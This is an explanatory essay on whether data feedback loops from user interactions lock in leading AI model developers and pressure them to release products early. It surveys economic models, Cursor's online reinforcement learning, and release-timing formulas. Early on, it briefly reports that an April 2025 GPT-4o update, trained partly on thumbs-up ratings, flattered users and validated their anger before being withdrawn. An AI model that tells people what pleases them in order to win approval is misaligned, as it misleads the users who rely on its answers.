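# How user feedback can lock in a leading AI model and push developers to release early

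## The claim and the terms it uses

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many uses; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on them. A narrow model does one job, such as the bank's model in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that predicts whether a customer will default on a loan. When people use a foundation model, they leave a record of what worked and what didn't, and the developer can train later versions on that record. The claim about this practice has two parts, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a developer with an early lead in users improves its model faster than its rivals and so keeps the lead. The second is that developers hoping to win that lead release their products before they have finished or fully tested them.

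User feedback here means anything a developer can learn from use: ratings, edits, retries, accepted suggestions and the conversations themselves. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, offers a clear example of how feedback reaches a model. The editor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model behind the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), three of the company's engineers, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describe how they train the model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

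"RL" stands for reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the engineers' simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion's average score is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model towards showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again, in rounds of one and a half to two hours. The resulting model became the default. It makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted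 suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was that programmers saw fewer bad suggestions.

Cursor's engineers depend on having many users now, which is not quite the same as having been the first to get them. Their method needs reactions to the current model, so last year's reactions would be of little use.

Makers of general chatbots mostly update their models more slowly. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other developers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months. But user feedback reaches those models too. OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve the behaviour of GPT-4. More feedback does not always make a better model, however. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in an update to a later model, GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and validated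 their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behaviour to the ratings, because users can favour agreeable answers.

### The steps of the claim

The claim is that a data feedback loop, which people in the industry often call a data flywheel, keeps a leading AI model ahead and pushes developers to release early. The developer trains the model on data from its use, the improved model draws more users, and those users supply more data. Rivals with fewer users improve more slowly, so the lead persists. A user won early is worth more than one won late, because the early user's data contribute to every later round of the loop. Developers who understand this release sooner, which leaves them less time to finish the product and do pre-release testing, meaning the checks of quality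 and safety that come before the public can use a model.

Whether the prospect of a lasting lead pushes developers to release early depends on what they believe. If they think the feedback loop is strong, they have a reason to hurry even if it is weak. They could also hold back when the loop is strong, for instance because a bad first release would drive away the users they wanted. Even developers in a hurry don't have to release an unfinished product to everyone. They can hire more testers, or they can use a staged release, which gives a small group access first and widens it as the company finds and fixes problems. A staged release would still bring in some user data early.

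Arguments about the first half of the claim use several terms from economics. A product has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive, or cheaper to supply, as more people adopt it. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which the leader keeps its position even against an equal or better rival. A company that leads because it has the best model is not locked in, however long it has led. A market can also be path dependent without lock-in, if chance decided the current leader but a better product would still replace it. Tipping is a market's movement towards one dominant firm once that firm's lead is large enough.

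Multi-homing is using two or more competing products at once. A programmer who puts the same question to two chatbots supplies data to both developers, which weakens the data feedback loop. A switching cost is whatever a user loses by changing products, whether money, time, habit, or a stored history of conversations. Switching costs can keep users with the leading product even if their data never improve it, so a lasting lead is poor evidence for the loop unless someone has ruled out switching costs.

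Economists also use the word "flywheel" for a related idea. In the formal model of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), the company that learns from users is a deployer, which builds an application on another company's AI model. With experience, the deployer can adapt that particular AI model at lower cost, which favours staying with the incumbent developer. This looks more like a switching cost than an AI model that gets better for everyone.

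### Where the lock-in argument comes from

Schrepel, a legal scholar, and Pentland, a computer scientist, set out the first half of the claim in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023). They borrow the idea of increasing returns from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who wrote about how competing technologies become locked in. They argue that more users lead to better training, which attracts more users and pays for further training. Developers therefore compete *for* the market rather than *in* it, and quality alone does not settle who wins. They write that "history matters" because random events and initial advantages could turn into lasting dominance.

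Schrepel and Pentland sort models by who has access to them and expect increasing returns to differ between the types. They expect significant increasing returns for general public models, such as ChatGPT, which are open to anyone on the internet. Ecosystem models serve a defined group, such as companies in one industry that pool their private data. Returns for these models are moderate because the gains stay within the use case. For example, a model tuned to help judges write decisions does not help a sporting-goods company plan its strategy. Personal models serve a single person or organisation and learn from that user's own data. Their returns are small because one user's tuning does little for the next, and Schrepel and Pentland expect strong competition with fairly low barriers to entry.

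For general public models, they give four reasons why large developers should grow larger, and only one involves learning from use. The others are that a developer with many users can afford to license exclusive databases (Reddit and Stack Overflow had begun to charge for theirs), that its reputation brings partnerships with other products, and that its revenue pays for advertising. All four would help big developers pull ahead, so a big developer's growing lead doesn't show whether user feedback contributed much to it.

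Schrepel and Pentland also limit their own argument. The learning curve, which relates the amount of user data to the quality of the product, flattens, so the ten-millionth user improves the model less than the first. A developer learns the most from its first users, which is a reason to get them soon. But a rival learns just as much from its own first users, so it can get most of the benefit from a modest number of people. Schrepel and Pentland therefore expect smaller developers to be able to reach similar quality, and they say that a developer that stays dominant will not necessarily have the superior model. That would be lock-in in the strict sense, but caused by something other than data, and they suggest watching consumer inertia and network effects among developers.

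The paper leaves open how steep the learning curve is and where it flattens. "Significant", "moderate" and "small" are judgements based on reasoning, not on an estimate of the curve. The paper does collect some evidence that the quality of data can make up for quantity. For example, a Berkeley laboratory's 13-billion-parameter chatbot, built on Meta's LLaMA model, competed with ChatGPT after learning from a smaller, better set of examples. Such findings weaken the case for lock-in, because a newcomer can then do without a large user base.

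In a footnote they quote an objection to the phrase "data network effects" from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist. Strictly, a network effect makes a product more valuable to each user because others use it too, as with a telephone. A company that uses customer data to improve its product is learning by doing, as factories have always done. A new telephone network with no subscribers is useless however good its equipment, but a new chatbot with no users can be as good as the leader's from the first day if its developer achieved that quality another way, for example by paying people to write and rate answers.

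This account covers which firms come to dominate, but not when they release models or how much they test them. The abstract of the journal version, Schrepel and Pentland's *Competition between AI foundation models* (2025), likewise covers only the concern about an AI market "frozen by a handful of players".

### Where the warning about early release comes from

The second half of the claim, about early release, has a different origin. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn of "dangerously competitive races" in which developers rapidly release unsafe models. They write that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush dangerous capabilities to outdo one another.

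Vipra and Korinek think developers are racing mostly for advantages other than user data. Training a leading model costs a great deal (an estimate for GPT-4 was over $100 million) and running it once more costs very little, so the average cost falls as the developer serves more people. The same model can also serve many industries, and the first developers to arrive can secure scarce data, computing power and skilled staff. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. They count the improvement a chatbot gets from training on its users' conversations as a network effect, and they call network effects "relatively minor" beside the economies of scale.

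Their argument about timing is more specific. Progress in language models seemed to them to come in jumps, so a leading developer that wants to stay ahead must make the next jump itself and bring it to market quickly. They saw signs of this after the release of ChatGPT, when Google stopped its long-standing practice of freely publishing AI research and began to hold papers back until it had turned the work into products. This is evidence that a rival's release changed Google's conduct, but it doesn't show whether Google tested its models less or rushed products out.

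They see danger in monopoly as well as in competition. A monopolist with large profits could afford to develop powerful models faster and could gain more influence over its regulators, but a responsible one might give society time to prepare. They advise keeping the market open to challengers while holding developers to high safety standards.

The full claim combines arguments from two sources. Schrepel and Pentland describe a feedback loop driven by users, but their analysis of competition doesn't mention haste. The haste comes from Vipra and Korinek, who think the loop is a small part of what developers gain from leading. Anyone arguing that *user feedback* makes developers release early has to show that developers are motivated by the feedback itself, and not only by the customers, revenue and reputation that any company gets by being first.

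### How the picture had changed by late 2024

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek wrote that GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and that one company had most of the market. Their revision, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), describes fierce competition. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare two answers. The best models were close substitutes. OpenAI's top model had a 55.3% chance of beating Google's, in second place, and a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, in fourth. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

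OpenAI nevertheless kept a large lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its having been first. If the data feedback loop reliably turned a lead in users into a lead in quality, OpenAI's technical advantage should have grown, but it shrank. Rivals also spent heavily on computing power and staff, and OpenAI's models might have been worse without the feedback, so the comparison is not a clean test. But the pattern is at least as consistent with user inertia as with learning from users.

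Korinek and Vipra now list four forces that could still tip the market: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops, and inertia. They point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of loss-making competition ended in a shake-out and a few survivors collected the profits. They write that the data feedback loop is real, but that user data are "not the main source of quality gains". They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which the loop can even favour a lagging firm if the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough.

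They also add a loop that doesn't need users. Laboratories use their own models to write code and do research, so the laboratory with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a business plan based on AI that improves AI, and on the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A loop of this kind could lock in a leader more firmly than user feedback does. But it is a weak reason for early release, because the model does this work inside the laboratory and a developer could run the loop while keeping its best model from the public.

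The revised paper makes one suggestive observation about release timing, which is that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after a competitor took the top place on the leaderboard, as Google did in August 2024. Rivalry over rank, rather than over data, would explain that timing. The paper also repeats, more briefly, the earlier warning that competition may encourage developers to cut corners on safety research, but it adds no new evidence for it.

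Prices since then do not look like those of a market that has tipped. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Cheaper computing and better methods could explain some of that fall even if one firm dominated, and a firm that hopes to dominate later may well charge low prices now.

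### What could test each link

A lead can persist out of habit, and a developer can hurry because its investors are impatient. Evidence for the two ends of the chain therefore doesn't establish the middle, and each link needs a test of its own. (A system card, in the last row, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.)

| Link | Evidence that could test it |
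|---|---|
| Use yields data | Developers' data policies and accounts of their training |
| Data improve the model | Experiments that vary the amount of user data and hold everything else fixed |
| A better model draws users | Usage records before and after a change in relative quality |
| The lead persists | Formal models of when it should; market shares over time; surveys of multi-homing and switching |
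| Early users are worth more than late ones | Measured learning curves, and formal models that use them |
| Developers release sooner | Release dates set beside rivals' releases; internal documents and testimony on why a firm chose its date |
| Products are less finished and less tested | System cards and records of testing time; case reports of faults that appeared after release |

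## Models of when learning from users locks in a leader

A data feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to keep a leader ahead. Formal models help distinguish weak loops from strong ones because building a model requires stating exactly how users choose, how quickly data improve the product and how rivals can respond. The main models reach very different conclusions. In one, almost any early lead ends in monopoly, while in another the firm that creates the most value always wins. Most of them are older than ChatGPT and rest on an assumed strength for the loop, not a measured one.

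### Arthur's model and the typewriter keyboard

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave economists their standard model of lock-in. Arthur had already explained how it works in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each makes one permanent choice. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters. An observer who knows everything except the order of arrival can't predict which technology will win.

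Suppose that a preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1. Someone who prefers B still chooses it when A leads by 6, because B remains worth 4 more to them. Once A leads by more than 10, everyone chooses A from then on, even people who prefer B. Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by 1. On average, it takes 121 adopters for one technology to get 11 ahead. A technology that gets 5 ahead purely by luck has a 73% chance of winning.

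The worse technology can win. Arthur also considers a market in which everyone has the same tastes, so the first adopter chooses whichever technology is better at the time and the other is never adopted. If A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 5 and gains 3, everyone chooses A, even though B would be worth 14 after three adoptions and A only 13.

Lock-in requires large gains from adoption. If adoption could never add more than 8 to a technology's value, it could not outweigh a preference worth 10, and both technologies would keep their followers. Unlike chatbot users, Arthur's adopters can't switch later, and they keep the version they chose, without later improvements. In his model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or pay to improve it.

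The economic historian Paul David provided the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, who invented the machine that Remington later sold, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, some of them with a more sensible layout. But touch typing, introduced late in the decade, was adapted to Remington's keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had those machines, which gave employers more reason to buy them. Other manufacturers switched to QWERTY because keyboards had become cheap to change while typists were still expensive to retrain. David says the industry settled on "the wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s,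 in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout repaid the cost within ten days.

The QWERTY keyboard is a better analogy for switching costs than for a data feedback loop. Its advantage came from compatibility between typists and machines, and Remington didn't learn anything from typists that made the keyboard better. Chatbot users, by contrast, write in ordinary language, which works just as well with a rival.

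The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the example and its lesson in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's experiments were poorly designed and that a later government trial found no benefit in retraining. They also thought lock-in to a clearly inferior product should be rare, because someone can profit by ending it. The owner of a better product can discount it, lend it out or pay for retraining until enough people have switched. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, adds that critics have also contested David's other cases, such as VHS against Betamax, and finds David's later reply to the critics "surprisingly weak and tentative".

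One reply is that path dependence doesn't require a bad outcome, since a market shaped by accidents can still settle on the best product. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David argues that critics have presumed policy conclusions that don't follow from the concept. He had also written in 1985 that his story was an illustration and did not show how much of the world works this way. These points defend path dependence adequately, but they don't refute Liebowitz and Margolis's claim about inferior products. That claim has some force for AI models because their owners have money to spend on winning users over.

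### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple calculation shows what separates a lead that fades from one that grows. It is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that two firms' products differ only in what the firms have learned from users, and that

- a firm's quality this period is *a* times the logarithm of its users last period;
- the logarithm of the ratio between the two firms' users is *b* times the gap in quality.

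The number *a* is the steepness of the learning curve, and *b* is how strongly users respond to quality. Putting the first line into the second gives

log(ratio of users now) = *ab* × log(ratio of users last period).

The product *ab* is the feedback strength. If it is 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks to its square root each period, so a 10:1 lead falls to 3.2:1 and then to 1.8:1. If it is 1.2, the same lead grows to 15.8:1 and then to 27.5:1. An early lead decides the outcome between equal firms if *ab* is above one, but eventually disappears if it is below one.

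The logarithm already includes diminishing returns. Going from 10 million users to 100 million improves the product only as much as going from 1 million to 10 million did. A lead can still grow if users react strongly enough to small differences in quality. Diminishing returns, a common objection to the idea of a data flywheel, therefore refute it only if the learning curve is flat enough to keep *ab* below one.

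Firms also differ in ways unrelated to user data. Suppose the follower has better researchers, whose work alone would give it twice as many users as the leader. With a feedback strength of 0.5, the follower overtakes the leader in the second period and ends up with a 4:1 lead, because the loop now amplifies the follower's advantage. With a feedback strength of 1.2, the leader stays ahead only if its initial lead is greater than 32:1. A 10:1 lead shrinks slowly at first and disappears in the sixth period. If the follower's advantage were 1.5:1 instead of 2:1, the leader would need an initial lead of only 7.6:1, so a 10:1 lead would last. Strong feedback can therefore protect a leader against a slightly better rival but not a much better one.

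Switching costs slow this process. For example, the new log ratio might be a weighted average of last period's ratio (weight 0.8) and the ratio that quality alone would produce (weight 0.2).

| Feedback strength and other conditions | Start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10:1 | 3.2:1 | 1.8:1 | 1.3:1 |
| 0.5, follower has a 2:1 quality edge | 10:1 | 1.6:1 | 1:1.6 | 1:2.5 |
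| 0.5, with switching costs | 10:1 | 7.9:1 | 6.5:1 | 5.4:1 |
| 1.2 | 10:1 | 15.8:1 | 27.5:1 | 53.5:1 |
| 1.2, follower has a 2:1 quality edge | 10:1 | 7.9:1 | 6.0:1 | 4.3:1 |
| 1.2, with switching costs | 10:1 | 11.0:1 | 12.1:1 | 13.3:1 |

In this version, switching costs affect how long a lead lasts but not whether it grows or shrinks. Market shares are hard to interpret because, over a few periods, they look much the same for a weak loop with high switching costs (the third row) and a strong loop facing a better rival (the fifth).

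As data age and lose value, the benefit of having been first disappears, but a firm that has more users now keeps its advantage. Suppose a leader serves 10 million users a period for ten periods before a rival arrives, and each firm then serves 10 million a period. If data never age, the leader has 11 times as much data as the rival after their first period together and 4.3 times as much after their third. If data lose half their value each period, the leader has twice as much useful data after the first period and 1.1 times as much after the third. If data last a single period, as in the formula above, the firms have equal amounts after their first period together. Cursor's training method is close to this last case because it needs reactions to the current model.

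Multi-homing, where people use more than one model, also weakens the loop. If 100 people mainly use the leader and 10 mainly use the follower, but 20 of the leader's users also give the follower their questions, the follower learns from 30 people. The leader's data advantage is then 3.3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

The calculation leaves out prices and investment, and it puts no limit on quality. If the learning curve has a ceiling, *a* falls towards zero as both firms grow, so feedback that was strong early on becomes weak as the market matures.

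### A model in which almost every lead ends in monopoly

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, add investment. Two firms take turns to improve their products, and users move freely to wherever quality is higher. When firm 1's quality exceeds firm 2's by Δ, firm 1 gets a share (1 + Δ)/2 of the users, so a gap of 1 gives it everyone. Users pay nothing, and each firm earns revenue in proportion to its share, as a search engine does from advertising. A firm that raises its quality by *x* pays

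γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*),

where *D* is the share of users it had in the previous period. The number γ measures how hard the product is to improve, and α measures how much user data help. A firm that had every user pays only the first part. A firm that had none pays α*x* on top of it.

They prove that over a long enough horizon the market tips from almost any starting gap, and the losing firm never recovers more than a negligible share. The range of starting gaps from which both firms keep some users throughout is narrower than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(*T*/2), where *T* is the number of periods. In one illustration (α = 0.4, γ = 1, *T* = 30), that is less than 0.13 out of a possible 2, or under 7% of starting points. The bound shrinks further as α or *T* grows.

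After the market tips, innovation almost stops. The losing firm knows that the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, so it stops investing. The leader knows this and stops investing too. Its users still produce data, which the leader keeps as a threat because it could use the data to push the rival out again if the rival came back.

Even a newcomer with better technology usually needs more than half of the users immediately after it enters to win the market. It can win with fewer if its innovation costs are much lower than the leader's, but a modest cost advantage isn't enough. This is lock-in in the strict sense, since a better innovator loses to a firm with more users.

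Prüfer and Schottmüller describe the conditions for tipping as "very mild" in their abstract. The conditions are mild in that any positive α is enough, but much of the result comes from how the model treats quality. Data last for only one period, whereas quality is permanent once achieved and has no upper limit, so a small cost advantage widens the gap every period. They acknowledge that if quality had a ceiling, the follower would catch up as the leader approached it.

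They also consider products that lose quality unless firms keep improving them. If a fraction μ of quality survives each period, the market still tips if μ(μ + α/(2γ)) is greater than one. With the same values of α and γ, the proof covers products that lose up to about 9.5% of their quality per period. If user data help more and innovation is easier (α = 0.9, γ = 0.5), it covers losses of up to about 35%. Whether AI models lose quality more slowly than that depends partly on the length of a period, which the theory doesn't specify.

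### A model in which the firm that creates the most value wins

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright let firms compete on price, and the danger of an inefficient monopoly largely disappears. An incumbent and a newcomer each sell a product that has some value without any learning and gains more from it. The gain grows with each period in which the firm serves the market, up to a maximum. All the customers in a period buy from whichever firm offers them the better deal. A firm can sell below cost to win them, because the data will make its product more valuable later. The *RAND Journal of Economics* published a revised version under the same title (Hagiu and Wright, 2023).

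The first case is across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from all its users to improve its product for everyone. In this case, a firm that wins one period wins every later one. The winner depends on the discounted value each firm would create if it served the market from now on, so a firm's prospects count as well as its present quality.

A made-up example shows how much this helps a newcomer. Suppose each period of serving the market adds 2 to a product's value, up to a maximum of 10, and firms discount the future by 10% a period. The incumbent has reached 10 and the newcomer starts at zero. If the newcomer won the market, it would catch up in five periods, and by Hagiu and Wright's formula its learning is worth 7.4 on average, after discounting. It wins if the rest of its product is at least 2.6 better than the incumbent's, even if its total quality today is much lower. If firms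 discount by 1% a period instead, it needs an edge of only 0.3.

The incumbent can still beat a rival whose underlying product is better by, say, 2. Whether this is lock-in depends on whether the incumbent's accumulated learning counts as part of its merit. Hagiu and Wright show that the outcome is socially optimal, because the rival's better product would not make up for losing what the incumbent has learned.

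This result depends on firms being able to subsidise customers. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only present quality, and the newcomer in the example would need a quality advantage of 10. A chatbot with a free tier is in a similar position, because a rival can't undercut a price of zero without paying people or giving them more for free. Developers with paid subscriptions and business customers have more room to discount.

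Hagiu and Wright also consider an S-shaped learning curve, where a firm learns nothing useful until it has a minimum amount of data, then improves steadily, and finally reaches its limit. With this curve, a technical advance that lets both firms learn from less data can strengthen or weaken the leader, depending on how mature the product is. If neither firm has reached the rising part of the curve, the advance helps the incumbent, which will get there first and now gets there sooner. If both are already on the rising part and the advance brings them closer to the limit, it helps the newcomer, because the incumbent has less time to benefit from its lead.

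Within-user learning, in which a product improves for one person from that person's own history, creates a switching cost that grows with use. The newcomer wins under the same condition as with across-user learning, but the winner earns less, because customers foresee that each purchase will tie them more closely to the seller and demand a lower price in return. If customers don't look ahead, the winner earns as much as it would from across-user learning.

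### Varian's objection and the role of expectations

Varian objects that improving a product with customer data is learning by doing, not a network effect. His objection fits Hagiu and Wright's simplest case, in which a firm learns only across users and improves its product between periods. Customers can then compare today's offers without having to guess which product others will choose, as buyers of the first telephones had to.

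Hagiu and Wright then add two realistic features, either of which produces a genuine network effect. The first is that a product can improve while people are using it, as an online service can. A customer's benefit then depends on how many others choose the same product at the same time. If everyone expects the others to stay with the incumbent, the newcomer competes as if it were always one period of learning behind. In the numerical example, this raises the edge it needs from 1.8 to 2.6. The second feature is a combination of across-user and within-user learning. A person whose history ties them to a product wants other people's data to improve that product. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from a real network effect in search, although anyone can switch to Bing for free.

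A chatbot combines the two kinds of learning if it remembers its user and its developer also trains it on everyone's conversations. Varian's distinction therefore doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, although the network effect could be small.

Prüfer and Schottmüller reject the comparison with learning by doing for another reason. An aircraft maker's experience is largely its engineers' knowledge, which a rival can gain by hiring them, but a rival that hires a search engine's programmers doesn't get the user data.

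### Separating data from reputation

An early firm gains both data and a reputation, and *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to separate their effects. The title refers to the problem of finding the best of several slot machines, or "bandits", by playing them. In the simulations, two firms choose among the same ten options, each with an unknown chance of pleasing a user. Users arrive one at a time and go to the firm with the better average over its last 100 results. Each firm learns only from the users who choose it.

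The firms can use different learning methods. A greedy firm always picks what looks best so far. A firm that uses Thompson sampling also tries less certain options, though less often as it learns. This helps it learn better in the long run but can make its early service worse. In the runs with a head start, the incumbent serves 200 users before the newcomer arrives. Aridor and colleagues repeated these runs with the incumbent keeping only the data from its head start, and again with it keeping only the reputation. The table shows the newcomer's share of users in one of their three test environments. If neither firm had a head start and both used the same method, each would get half the users.

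| Newcomer's method | Incumbent's method | Full head start | Data only | Reputation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Greedy | Thompson sampling | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Thompson sampling | Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 1% | 2% |

An advantage in either data or reputation is large by itself. Between two greedy firms, the two advantages are worth the same, and having both adds little. When the incumbent uses the better learning method, data are worth more than reputation. Aridor and colleagues use these results to answer economists, including Varian, who expect diminishing returns to data to limit the feedback loop. They argue that measuring one firm learning alone misses the effect of competition, in which a small lead also determines which firm gets the next user.

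The simulations also show that a worse method can win. When the firms start together with only 20 free users each to practise on, a firm using Thompson sampling gets 31% of the market against a greedy rival, because its early experiments drive users away. On average, the contest is effectively decided after about 70 of the 2,000 users. With 250 free users each, the firm using Thompson sampling gets 72%.

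Much of this lock-in depends on how users choose. In the simulations by Aridor and colleagues, users all go to the firm with the higher score, however small the difference, which amounts to a very large *b* in the feedback calculation. When 10% of users picked a firm at random instead, the better method recovered, reaching 43% of the market after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without the random users, it was still at 30%. People who try a second chatbot out of curiosity could have a similar effect, although the recovery in the simulations was slow.

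### Lock-in without a better model

In the model by Xu and colleagues, the quality of the AI models is fixed, and only the application company's skill in adapting the incumbent developer's model improves with use. Openness, the information and tools that the incumbent makes public, also helps the company adapt that model, but some of this material would help it adapt a rival's model too. If the two developers' terms are otherwise equal, the company stays when its experience helps it more with the incumbent's model than the public material would help it with the rival's. For example, it stays if experience has made it 30% more efficient with the incumbent's model and the public material would make it 20% more efficient with the rival's.

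The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is. When learning is weak, the incumbent charges a high fee, discloses everything and lets the customer leave later. When learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but discloses less, to make leaving harder. When learning is stronger still, cutting the fee can be worthwhile, because the extra use builds enough experience to keep the customer despite greater openness. An incumbent that expects strong learning therefore gives up revenue now to gain early use, and it can do so without releasing anything early.

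Xu and colleagues also consider experience that a company can partly reuse with another model, which makes it harder for the incumbent to keep the customer. How easily experience carries over therefore matters as much for lock-in as the amount of it.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether a follower can ever catch up. In the feedback calculation, quality depends only on last period's data, so a follower can recover if the loop is weak. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume that improvements last and accumulate, so even weak learning widens the gap. When products lose quality over time, their proof of tipping requires μ(μ + α/2γ) > 1, which plays the same role as a feedback strength above one. If quality decays fast enough, the proof no longer holds. Hagiu and Wright cap learning in their main case, and a newcomer that can spend enough money can reach the cap.

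Whether firms can set prices matters almost as much. Firms don't set prices in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model or in the bandit simulations, so a newcomer with a worse product today can't compensate its first users with a lower price. In Hagiu and Wright's model it can, and firms know exactly what the resulting losses will bring. Real investors don't, so a newcomer that would eventually have the better product could fail because nobody will fund its losses. Hagiu and Wright's assumptions exclude this problem.

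Researchers also disagree about how technical change affects a leader's advantage. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, who study business strategy, argued in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005) that being first helps most where both the technology and the market change slowly. Rapid technical change gives later entrants repeated chances to offer something better. Prüfer and Schottmüller expect user data to keep its value when a new technology arrives. Both views can be right, but for different kinds of data. A record of what people ask for may help to train a new kind of model, while a record of which of the old model's suggestions they accepted may be of little use.

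For foundation models, rapid change probably makes lock-in through user data less likely. It makes some data obsolete and gives rivals large quality advantages that don't come from users. Developers also compete on price, and many can afford to lose money. Feedback strength could still exceed one for particular products, such as code editors with a steady supply of accepted and rejected suggestions. The theory doesn't determine how steep the learning curve is, which researchers have measured most directly in web search. It also takes each firm's arrival date as given, so explaining the decision to release early requires separate models.

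## Models of when firms release early and test less

Each week of testing removes some faults from a product but delays the developer's first revenue and first user data. Economists modelled this decision for ordinary software long before ChatGPT, and newer work applies similar ideas to AI. Hardly any of it models firms as competing for user data. A short formula helps to connect the models because most differences between them are in the size of one of four numbers.

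### A simple release rule

Like the feedback calculation above, the rule is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that a product released today would do an expected harm of *H*, and that each week of testing removes the same fraction of the harm that remains. After *T* weeks the expected harm is *H* exp(−*kT*), where *k* measures how fast testing works. Each week of delay costs the firm *v*. The firm bears a share *s* of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and other people bear the rest. The firm's total cost is

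*vT* + *sH* exp(−*kT*).

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it saves the firm more harm than the delay costs. At the best stopping point the two are equal, so *ksH* exp(−*kT*) = *v*, which gives

*T* = ln(*ksH*/*v*)/*k*.

The expected harm left in the product at release is then *v*/(*ks*). If *v* is larger than *ksH*, the firm doesn't test at all.

| Case | *v* | *s* | *k* | *H* | Weeks of testing | Expected harm left |
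|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Early users' data double the cost of delay | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 3.2 | 20 |
| The firm also bears only half the harm | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 40 |
| Starting case with a product twice as dangerous | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Starting case with tests that work twice as fast | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 | 5 |

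User data can double *v* only if they are worth as much as everything else the firm loses by waiting a week, including sales, publicity and customers who go to rivals. If data initially made up a fifth of *v* and then doubled in value, *v* would rise from 5 to 6. The firm would test for 4.2 weeks and leave a harm of 12, fairly close to the starting case. A week's data could be worth much more if the feedback strength is above one, because a small early lead then grows.

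The firm tests a more dangerous product for longer, until the remaining harm is the same as it would be for a safer product. Better tests let the firm stop sooner and with less harm remaining. A short testing period is therefore weak evidence that a product is unsafe.

An early release can also be best for society. Suppose a week's delay costs society *w*, which includes lost benefits to customers that the firm can't charge for but excludes revenue that would only have moved from one firm to another. The best amount of harm to leave is *w*/*k*, so the firm tests too little only if *v*/*s* is greater than *w*. A firm that bears most of the harm and has no rivals could easily test for too long.

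### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that can release a product with bugs and repair it afterwards. A software company can write one patch and send it to all its customers at almost no extra cost, whereas a carmaker has to pay to repair every faulty car. Patching therefore becomes cheaper per customer as the market grows, which gives the software company a reason to release sooner with more bugs and to spend more on patches.

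In the release rule, patching lowers *H* because customers live with each bug for less time. If it halved *H* to 50 in the starting case, the firm would release after 3.2 weeks instead of 4.6. The product would have more bugs at release, but the expected harm would still be 10.

Arora and colleagues nevertheless found that a monopolist releases *later*, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society, and they kept this result in the 2006 journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later*. One possible reason, based on the release rule, is that customers can lose more from a week's wait than the firm does. When two firms compete in the 2003 paper's model, the one whose product is worth more to customers enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the firm invests more in fixing them.

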